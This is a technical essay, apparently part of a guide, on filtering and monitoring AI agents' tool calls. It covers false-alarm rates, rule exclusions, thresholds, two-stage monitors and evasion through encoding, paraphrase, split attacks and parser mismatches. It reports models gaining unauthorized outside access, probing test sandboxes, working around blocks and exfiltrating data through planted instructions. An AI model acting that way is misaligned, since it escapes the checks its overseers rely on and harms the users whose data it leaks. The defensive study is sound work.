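The arithmetic holds only if a detector performs as well at the shop as in its test. Sommer and Paxson gave reasons to doubt this in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on machine learning for intrusion detection. Machine learning is best at recognizing things that resemble its training examples, but an intrusion detector also has to handle attacks and harmless activity absent from its training data. Network traffic varies so much that unusual but harmless activity is common, and each false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

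Abbasi and colleagues found all these problems in detectors for agents. They trained several on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions. One detector combined the number of calls to each tool with features such as session length, and had an AUROC of 0.879. At a 2% attack rate, it still raised 12 false alerts for every true one.

The detector's precision also depended on the mix of harmless sessions. It flagged 11.8% of the plain harmless sessions, but 38.7% of the hard ones, which are easier to mistake for attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were plain and 3.9% if all were hard. A company whose agents write code or investigate break-ins may see precision closer to the lower figure.

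New tools caused more false alarms. When the researchers hid all the tool names, as if every tool were new to the detector, its false positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. For a neural network that read the sequence of calls, the rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The researchers largely prevented this increase by replacing some tool names with "unknown" during training, so that the network learned to work without them. Its false positive rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

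No such fix helped on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, where every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. One of them, a text classifier, had scored 0.999 on AgentDrift. It had learned quirks of that dataset, such as the string "2026", which appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and only 5% of the attacked ones.

Meta's AlignmentCheck, a judge with no training on either dataset, did much better. It prompts a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These scores may be somewhat too high because Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

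Even so, the judge's false positive rate varied with the model and the traffic. With Llama, it flagged 17.3% of harmless AgentDojo sessions. With Claude, it flagged 3.8% of those sessions but 31.3% of harmless AgentDrift sessions. The shop can't know in advance which figure applies to its tickets, so it has to measure the rate on them.

### Trials, exclusions and thresholds

Operators usually measure the false alarm rate by running a trial in which the filter logs its verdicts but blocks nothing, so any real attack goes through. Somebody also has to review the flagged calls, because the log doesn't show which alerts are false. A trial can miss infrequent legitimate work, such as a yearly stocktake. And since the agent never receives a refusal, the trial doesn't show how it would react to one.

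False alarms can expose private data in the log. CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* gives the example of a user whose password is `/bin/bash`. The password matches a rule for shell commands, so every login writes it to the log in plain text. At the shop, a false alarm on `send_email` could copy part of a customer's letter into a log that more people can read.

Once the shop knows which rules misfire, it can write exclusions for them. CRS advises against editing the rules themselves, because the next update would undo the changes. An exclusion can switch off a rule entirely or only for one field, and for all requests or only some. In CRS's example, a blog lets its writers use HTML. The heading `<h1>Welcome To My Blog</h1>` triggers a cross-site scripting rule at paranoia level 2, so the operator exempts the field that holds the post and leaves the rule on everywhere else.

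The shop could do the same for a reply that mentions `/etc/passwd`, which matches rules 930120 and 932160. Web applications usually have a different address for each function, and an exclusion can refer to that address. Calls to every tool on an MCP server go to the same address, but since July 2026 a header gives the tool's name:

```apache
SecRule REQUEST_HEADERS:Mcp-Name "@streq send_email" \
    "id:1000,phase:1,pass,t:none,nolog,\
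    ctl:ruleRemoveTargetById=930120;ARGS:json.params.arguments.body,\
    ctl:ruleRemoveTargetById=932160;ARGS:json.params.arguments.body"
```

This makes the firewall skip the two rules for the `body` of `send_email` and apply them to everything else, including the `url` of `read_page`. The exclusion is safe only if the tool server refuses calls whose header and body don't match.

Every exclusion is a gap in the filter, and somebody has to review it when the tool changes. CRS has ready-made exclusions for popular web applications such as WordPress, and similar packages for widely used tool servers would save each company from repeating the work.

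The CRS project expects operators to do some of this tuning. In *False Negatives, False Positives*, Michela writes that the team would rather have administrators write a reasonable number of exceptions than miss attacks. But the team accepted missed requests in one case, after a user reported SQL queries in the header that identifies the browser. Extending four rules to that header at paranoia level 2 raised coverage of the reported requests to 82% but also caused false positives. The team left the rules unchanged because the queries looked like random garbage that would not have worked as attacks.

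Raising a detector's threshold is easier than writing exclusions, but it can make the detector miss most injected instructions. On AgentDojo, PIGuard caught about three quarters of the injections at its default threshold while flagging 20% of the harmless results. When Liu raised the threshold until it flagged only 1% of the harmless results, it caught 2.1% of the injections. Choosing a better detector helps far more than adjusting the threshold. Horizon-Labs, which its developers trained on data resembling tool results, caught 82.2% at the same false positive rate.

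Changing how text is presented to the detector can also reduce false alarms. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly affected how many attacks it caught. Another classifier, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of a text. When Liu labelled τ-bench results as tool results instead of "other", the share of harmless ones that Sheltron flagged fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. These changes take almost no effort, but PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the injections at the strict threshold.

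A threshold also has to suit the current traffic. Abbasi and colleagues tried to reset thresholds for unfamiliar tools using 200 unlabelled sessions, choosing the value that restored the original number of alerts. The detector that combined tool counts with behavior still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless sessions, depending on the type of work. The neural network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when they reset its threshold this way, assuming a 2% attack rate. The shop can use a threshold to limit the number of alerts, but this does not make them more accurate.

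### A cheap scan before a careful one

A company can run a fast filter that flags too much, then use a slower one to check only the flagged sessions. Suppose the shop sends its 719 alerts to a judge with the error rates reported in *StepShield*, and the two filters' mistakes are independent. The judge would keep 8.8 of the 9.3 true alerts and 40 of the 709 false ones. Precision would rise from 1.3% to 18%, and the judge would check 93% fewer sessions than if it checked every session.

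Even then, more than four alerts in five would be false. The actual share is probably higher, because sessions that the fast filter wrongly flags are probably also harder than average for the judge. The judge would need a false positive rate of about 1.2% on these sessions for half the remaining alerts to be true.

In daily use, 49% of the alerts from Uber's two-stage monitor are false, which meets that goal. But the monitor mostly finds exposed passwords and keys, which may be much more common than hijacked agents. A monitor that looked only for hijackings would probably produce a larger share of false alerts.

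As with Google's and Uber's monitors, anything the first filter misses never reaches the more careful one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where the company's models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts led the company to three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth incident.

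Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A scan that loose would overwhelm human analysts, but it makes sense if a model does the reading and missing an incident would be worse than paying for the review.

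### Alert, block or ask

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the system responds to it. If the shop only raises alerts, a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time. If it blocks every flagged session, it may stop nine attacks a day, but 709 customers with ordinary questions get no answer. According to CRS, wrong blocks create pressure to switch off the rules or remove the firewall.

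*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Acting on every alert is wasteful when attackers are rare, but ignoring the alerts makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for deciding when to respond. The shop could wait too, by holding a suspicious email for half an hour without upsetting many customers. A coding agent that runs hundreds of commands in a session could not pause that long for each suspicious one.

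Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a strict policy for the company's own tests. A classifier watches for models that aggressively probe or try to escape the test environment, or that unexpectedly obtain internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm there wastes one test run, but at the shop the same policy would leave a customer's ticket unfinished.

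The shop could instead ask an employee to approve or refuse each flagged call. Of the 719 requests a day, 709 would be harmless, so someone who approved everything without reading would be right 98.6% of the time. The ten attacks would look much like the other requests, and the employee would have little reason to expect them.

Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. Axelsson also mentions old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to hearing it go off. CRS likewise warns that people may ignore alerts from a system prone to false positives, and so overlook real attacks.

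None of this evidence comes from people approving tool calls. Employees might do better if each request showed a clear mismatch, or worse if approving were the only way to finish their own work. Either way, the shop should reserve approval for a few calls where a person can make a quick and informed decision, such as emails to addresses that aren't on the ticket. An SQL query that merely contains an unusual keyword is a poor candidate, because most support staff couldn't judge it.

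### How an agent reacts to a wrong block

A person who sees "403 Forbidden" usually gives up or complains. An agent receives the refusal as text and may respond in several ways. It may stop, so the task fails. It may send the same call again, and a fixed rule will block it and produce another alert each time. Or it may try another route, such as rewording the argument, splitting the request or using a different tool. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around a restriction. According to Search Engine Journal, the company described most of the behavior in its report as this kind of persistence.

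When a tool call is blocked, the user would often want the agent to find another way to do the task. If a rule blocks a search for "drop-leaf table", the agent can search for "folding table" and still help the customer. But if the gateway wrongly refuses an email to the courier, the agent might email the customer instead and ask them to forward the message. That would comply with a rule about recipients, but it would make the shop look incompetent.

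A task can also fail halfway. The n8n user tried adding the blocks of JavaScript one at a time, and the firewall sometimes rejected an update partway through the sequence. An agent that did the same could leave an incomplete workflow, which might be worse than no change.

These workarounds can also cause more false alarms. Attackers reword refused calls and try again too, so a session monitor could treat the agent's response to a false alarm as evidence of an attack.

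A clear refusal helps an agent respond correctly to a blocked call. The n8n user received a generic block page from Cloudflare instead of an error from n8n, so an agent could not have told whether the request was forbidden, too large or badly formed. The shop's gateway could return a message such as "This address is not on the ticket. Do not retry. Pass the ticket to a member of staff." A model might still not follow those instructions, so the gateway should also refuse further emails from the session until an employee has looked at the ticket. The customer would still get a reply, but would wait longer for it.

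## Evasion and how filters can be hardened

Unlike false alarms, which happen by accident, many missed attacks are deliberate, because an attacker can study a filter and change the attack until it gets through. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) explained that this was so easy with network monitors because a passive monitor has to predict what the receiving machine will do with the traffic. If the prediction is wrong, the monitor checks one message while the machine acts on another.

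An attacker can cause this by sending packets that the monitor accepts and the machine discards. The extra letters in those packets break up the word that a signature looks for. If the machine instead accepts a packet that the monitor discards, the monitor never reads part of the attack. The attacker can also overload the monitor, since a passive monitor that stops working leaves the network open. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products of the time, and all were vulnerable to every type of attack.

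*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) proposed a device that sits in the traffic's path and rewrites ambiguous packets so that the monitor and the receiving machine interpret them the same way. Tool-call filters need similar normalization when an attacker changes an argument's encoding or exploits differences between two parsers. This normalization does not help when the attacker changes the wording or spreads the harm over several calls.

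### Changed encoding

Changing the encoding of an argument alters its characters but not what the tool does with it. Pattern rules are the most vulnerable to this because they match particular characters. An allowlist blocks any value that isn't on the list, however the attacker encodes it.

The filter has to canonicalise each argument by decoding it exactly as the tool does. In web addresses, for example, `%20` stands for a space and `%25` for a percent sign, so `%2520` becomes `%20` after one round of decoding and a space after two. If the filter decodes once and the tool decodes twice, the filter checks the wrong text. If the filter decodes more often than the tool, it can flag text that the tool would treat as harmless. The shop could decode each argument until it stops changing and send anything that needed several rounds to a person, much as ClawGuard does with disguised commands.

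The model itself undoes some disguises when it writes the tool call. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, put a disguised file name in a shared document and had ten models try to create the file. A filter checked only the raw text of each call for the forbidden name. In 120 trials, 100 calls contained some form of the name. In 72 of them, the model had written the name plainly, and the filter blocked the call. The other 28 got through, but none created the forbidden file. In most of these, the model had kept the disguise as literal characters, so the tool created a harmless file with an odd name.

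The disguise survived more often inside a block of JSON text that the models had to copy exactly into an argument. It remained in 72 of 84 calls, and it passed the filter when the researchers replayed those calls. A filter therefore has to decode structured text inside an argument as well as the argument itself.

### Changed wording

A file path has to stay a file path, but an attacker can ask a model for the same thing in countless ways. Changed wording therefore does the most damage to pattern rules that read prose, such as web pages and tool descriptions. Agent Threat Rules (ATR), the open rule collection, shows how much depends on the choice of test. The project's documentation on Socket gives these recall figures, measured on 23 May 2026, when the rules were at version 3.0.0-alpha.1:

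| Public test set | Contents | Items | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | A security tool's own test cases | 6 | 100% |
| OWASP LLM Top 10 | Examples of listed risks | 56 | 100% |
| MITRE ATLAS | Examples of catalogued attacks | 182 | 100% |
| hh-rlhf | People's attempts to make a model misbehave | 4,957 | 99.1% |
| garak, in the wild | Known jailbreaks | 650 | 98.0% |
| promptfoo | A security tool's own test cases | 44 | 79.5% |
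| LLM Guard | A security tool's own test cases | 44 | 72.7% |
| HackAPrompt | Entries in a prompt injection contest | 4,780 | 66.0% |
| PINT | Prompt injections | 850 | 63.2% |
| garak, full | All of garak's types of attack | 3,475 | 38.5% |
| JailbreakBench | Plain requests for harmful help | 100 | 5.0% |
| HarmBench | Plain requests for harmful help | 400 | 2.5% |
| AdvBench | Plain requests for harmful help | 520 | 1.3% |
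| PromptBench | Paraphrased attacks | 3,280 | 0.0% |
| PromptInject | Paraphrased attacks | 1,080 | 0.0% |

Garak is Nvidia's tool for testing models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The project advertises a result of 97.1% on garak's known jailbreaks for version 2.2.1. But the 2.2 release had just added coverage for 193 garak probes, according to the version 2.2.1 documentation on Pkg Stats, so the figure mainly shows that the rules match attacks their developers had already studied.

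The two zeros are the main weakness, and the project says its patterns cannot match such paraphrases. The low scores on AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench matter less, because those sets test whether a model refuses to help with things like bomb-making, which ATR's patterns do not try to detect. But those low scores make the 99.1% on hh-rlhf look odd, since people who try to make a model misbehave often ask for similar help. Rules written with hh-rlhf in mind would explain the gap.

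The documentation also lists 100% precision for nearly every set. Most of the sets contain only attacks, so every match is correct by definition and the figure doesn't measure false alarms. Most of the items are messages to a chatbot, so recall on tool results could be quite different.

Agent Threat Rules' *Research* page acknowledges that a polite paraphrase of a known attack gets past the rules. It also says that all the patterns are in English, although newer documentation mentions rules for attacks in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

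### Wording in skill files

Filters that classify text by its meaning are the obvious defence against paraphrased attacks. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these filters add to detection, using skill files instead of tool calls. A skill can contain scripts as well as instructions, so an attacker can put the harmful part in either. The benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular harmless ones. A language model generated most of the malicious skills, and the researchers ran each of those in an isolated environment to check that it worked.

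| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 384 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, a language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| Sentry's scanner with a language model | 98.4% | 937 |

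The two signature services at the top missed more than 70% of the malicious skills but almost never raised a false alarm. Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner raised its recall from 35.6% to 92.7%, but also raised its false positive rate from 9.6% to 36.6%. Many harmless skills install software or request access tokens, and the language model often misclassified this as an attack.

Most scanners did worse when the attack was in the instructions rather than in code. AI-Infra-Guard's recall fell from 99.2% for malicious code to 74.8% for malicious instructions, and Cisco's rules fell from 46.9% to 18.7%. Sentry's scanner had 97.6% recall on malicious instructions, although the paper's abstract states that even the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. The 97.6% may overstate how well Sentry's scanner works, because the benchmark accepted a malicious instruction if the test agent either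 obeyed it or noticed it and refused. A language model had therefore already recognized some of the test cases.

Hiding an instruction also makes an attack less likely to work. Of the skills with instructions in comments or invisible characters, 62.5% passed the check of whether they worked, compared with 89.7% of those whose whole text was a cover story.

Guo and colleagues also scored the scanners on only the 703 malicious skills they had found in public collections. VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, close to the highest score. Two accounts had published 81% of these skills, and nearly all of the 703 delivered malware, which antivirus engines recognize well. VirusTotal found 99.3% of the malware skills but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials. A company that tested scanners only on recent real attacks could therefore buy one that fails when attackers change their method.

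A language model that filters by meaning can also miss attacks that use new wording. The guard models, for example, rarely detected poisoned tool descriptions. Limits on tool calls are a useful second defense because they do not depend on wording.

### Harm spread over several calls

An attacker can also split an attack into steps that each look harmless, as in the theft from the shop. Filters that read the meaning of one call at a time are the most vulnerable to this. ATR also evaluates each event separately, so it misses an attacker who slowly gains an agent's trust over 20 messages.

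Session monitoring is the natural defense against attacks spread across several requests, but the monitor has to connect the right steps. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that plant something in one plausible request and use it in a later one in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*. These attacks succeeded 30.9% of the time against an unprotected agent and between 24.1% and 32.5% against three existing defenses. Adding automatically revised rules on the agent's actions left the rate at 26.5%. A written security policy that the agent reads as it works, revised in the same way, reduced it to 4.8%. Such a policy can make the agent suspicious of how a request relates to earlier ones, which a rule about a single action cannot do.

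Splitting an attack does not always hide it. In some of the skills in Guo and colleagues' benchmark, the instructions prepared a file and a script used it, so neither part needed to look fully malicious. The scanners that used a language model to read both parts detected about 99% or more of these skills.

Separate sessions are harder to connect than separate steps. Suppose an attacker opened 100 tickets with the shop and obtained five customers' addresses through each. No single session would look unusual. To notice the theft, the shop would need to compare daily totals, such as how many customers' records the agent read and how many customers wrote in. Separate agents cause the same problem. CloneGuard, an open-source monitor for coding agents, follows one session at a time and, according to its documentation, misses thefts in which one agent passes the data to another.

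The shop could avoid most of this by using the version of `query_orders` that looks up only the current customer's orders, because an attacker could then no longer steal other customers' orders a few at a time.

### One parse for the filter and the tool

A filter and a tool can parse the same bytes as two different calls, so the filter approves one call and the tool runs the other. Allowlists that limit calls are the most vulnerable to this because they check only for exact values, not for other signs of an attack.

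The remedy is to parse each call once and give the tool the result instead of the original bytes. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz built such a system, which works like this:

1. The gateway parses the call, including any argument that the operator has marked as containing JSON text.
2. It keeps only the fields in the tool's approved schema and fills in any default values.
3. The filter checks the parsed call.
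4. The gateway writes the approved call out in a canonical form, in which each field appears once and each value has one spelling. It adds a seal, computed from the call, its ID and a secret key that it shares with the tool server.
5. The tool server checks the seal before it reads the call, and runs the call only under that ID.

Suppose the shop's agent, or some software on the way, produced these arguments for `query_orders`:

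`{"order_id": "48213", "priority": "high"}`

The approved schema contains only `order_id`, so the gateway would forward this:

`{"order_id":"48213"}`

The researchers compared this design with simpler ones on 7,412 crafted inputs. Without any defense, 361 of the inputs made the tool run the attacker's action on one common pairing of filter and tool. Strict validation against the schema let 352 of these through because they matched the schema. Parsing the call for the filter but forwarding the original bytes stopped none of the 361, since the tool parsed them again in its own way. The shared parse stopped every input on each pair they tried and blocked none of 1,120 harmless calls.

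Comparing the results of two parsers works only if the parsers disagree on the inputs that the filter and the tool read differently, though it seems to take less work than the alternative. In the tests, each pair of parsers missed some attacks.

Each part of the shared parse was necessary. Keeping fields that were not in the schema let 48 inputs through, and leaving JSON text inside arguments unparsed let through up to 148. Without the seal, an attacker between the gateway and the tool could change the call on five of the six tools tested.

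Dropping extra fields also stops an attack that uses no byte tricks. A malicious server copied a well-known file tool and added one required field, and a shared note contained instructions for filling it in. Three models sent the user's workstation name through that field in 29 of 30 trials. The filter checked the calls against the official schema, which permits extra fields, so it approved them and left the field out of its log. With the shared parse, the field never reached the server, which then rejected the calls as incomplete. A schema that forbids extra fields, like that of the shop's `query_orders`, would also have stopped these calls.

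The design does not check the type of each value, so the shop would need a separate type check. It parses JSON text only in marked arguments, and the researchers found no existing schema with such marks. If an honest supplier adds a required field, calls to that tool will fail until the shop approves the new schema.

An organization that cannot change its tool servers can at least log what each tool receives alongside what the filter approved. Investigators can then find any difference, but only after the call has run. MCP's rule that servers compare headers with the body is a narrower protection against the same mismatch.

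None of this makes the filter's decision correct. It only ensures that the decision applies to the call that runs.

### Rules that a model rewrites

People usually repair a filter by studying what it missed and writing a new rule. HARD, a system by Ruan and colleagues, uses language models to do this. It runs an agent against a set of attacks and collects the failures. One model attributes each failure to a part of the defense, and another rewrites that part. The system can change the security policy that the agent reads, the rules that check its actions, or both. The cycle then repeats.

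The table shows how often attacks succeeded, in percent. The third column gives the best of the three handwritten defenses for each attack.

| Attack | No defense | Handwritten | Rewritten rules | Rewritten policy | Both rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request from the user | 66.3 | 36.1 | 53.0 | 16.9 | 12.1 |
| Instructions planted in content | 20.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| False entry in the agent's memory | 63.9 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 13.9 |
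| Poisoned skill | 60.5 | 39.5 | 45.7 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| Harmful request, refined after each try | 36.1 | 30.1 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 26.5 |

The rewritten defenses did very well against the fixed attacks in the first four rows. The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the last column, but the pattern is the same. The action rules, which are the part most like a firewall's rules, helped least on their own, so a company that automated only those would see little benefit.

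In the last row, an attacking model revised its request after seeing how the agent responded. The rewritten defense beat the best handwritten one by only 3.6 percentage points. The percentages fit a test of 83 attacks, so the difference would be three attacks. The attacker was not very strong, since it succeeded less often against the unprotected agent than the fixed requests did. The researchers tested this attacker only with harmful requests from the user, not with instructions planted in a web page.

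Rewriting can also make a defense too strict. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the defense against false memories, attack success fell from 63.9% to 20.3%, but the share of users' tasks that the agent completed during attacks fell from 57.8% to 7.2%. The agent still completed 94.9% of tasks when there was no attack, so testing with only harmless traffic would not have revealed the problem.

In ATR's own automatic process, a language model reviews any threat that three independent scanners report, and the project promises every user a new rule within an hour. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker can trick an automatic response into acting against legitimate users, and someone who controlled three scanners might get ATR to release a rule that blocks harmless text. The shop could protect itself by replaying a week of harmless tickets through each new rule before turning on blocking.

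### Why fixed tests overstate protection

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Their attacks all repeat the same steps. They propose an input, see how the defended system responds, score the result, and use the score to choose the next input. A program ran some of these searches, and people ran others in a contest with more than 500 participants. Two of the defenses try to keep an agent focused on the user's request, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adapted attacks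 succeeded more than 95% of the time. Contest participants found 265 successful attacks on the defense that marks text and 178 on the one that repeats the request.

Fixed tests mislead partly because their attacks are old. Researchers collected attacks that worked against earlier models, and developers have since had time to train on them or write rules for them, as ATR did with garak. The tests also give the attacker no feedback. Even if a filter stops 99% of the variants of an attack, an attacker with 200 independent tries has an 87% chance of finding one that works. Against a fixed rule, that variant then works every time until somebody changes the rule.

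*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, shows how scoring alone can hide a defense's weakness to attackers who adapt. In its 21 scenarios, a language model attacks, reads the response and changes its approach in the next round. Attacks succeeded on the first attempt 0% to 1% of the time, so counting only that attempt would make almost any defense look safe.

A 95% success rate in an adaptive test means that the search eventually found a working attack in 95% of the cases, not that 95% of attempts get through. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not how much effort that would take. The shop's attacker may give up before finding an attack that works.

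How much feedback an attacker gets depends on the filter. Anyone can download a public rule set such as ATR or the Core Rule Set and test variants of an attack on their own machine, without leaving a trace in the shop's logs. To test a private allowlist, an attacker has to open real tickets, and the shop can limit how many each customer opens and investigate customers with several refused calls. The shop should also keep the agent from quoting refusals to customers. A message such as "This address is not on the ticket" helps the agent, but an attacker who saw it would learn which check to work around.

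Before relying on a filter, the shop could give the filter's rules to a few testers, let them revise their attacks after every refusal, and record how many attempts each success takes. If the shop later changes the rules, the testers have to start again, because their old attacks were adapted to the old rules.
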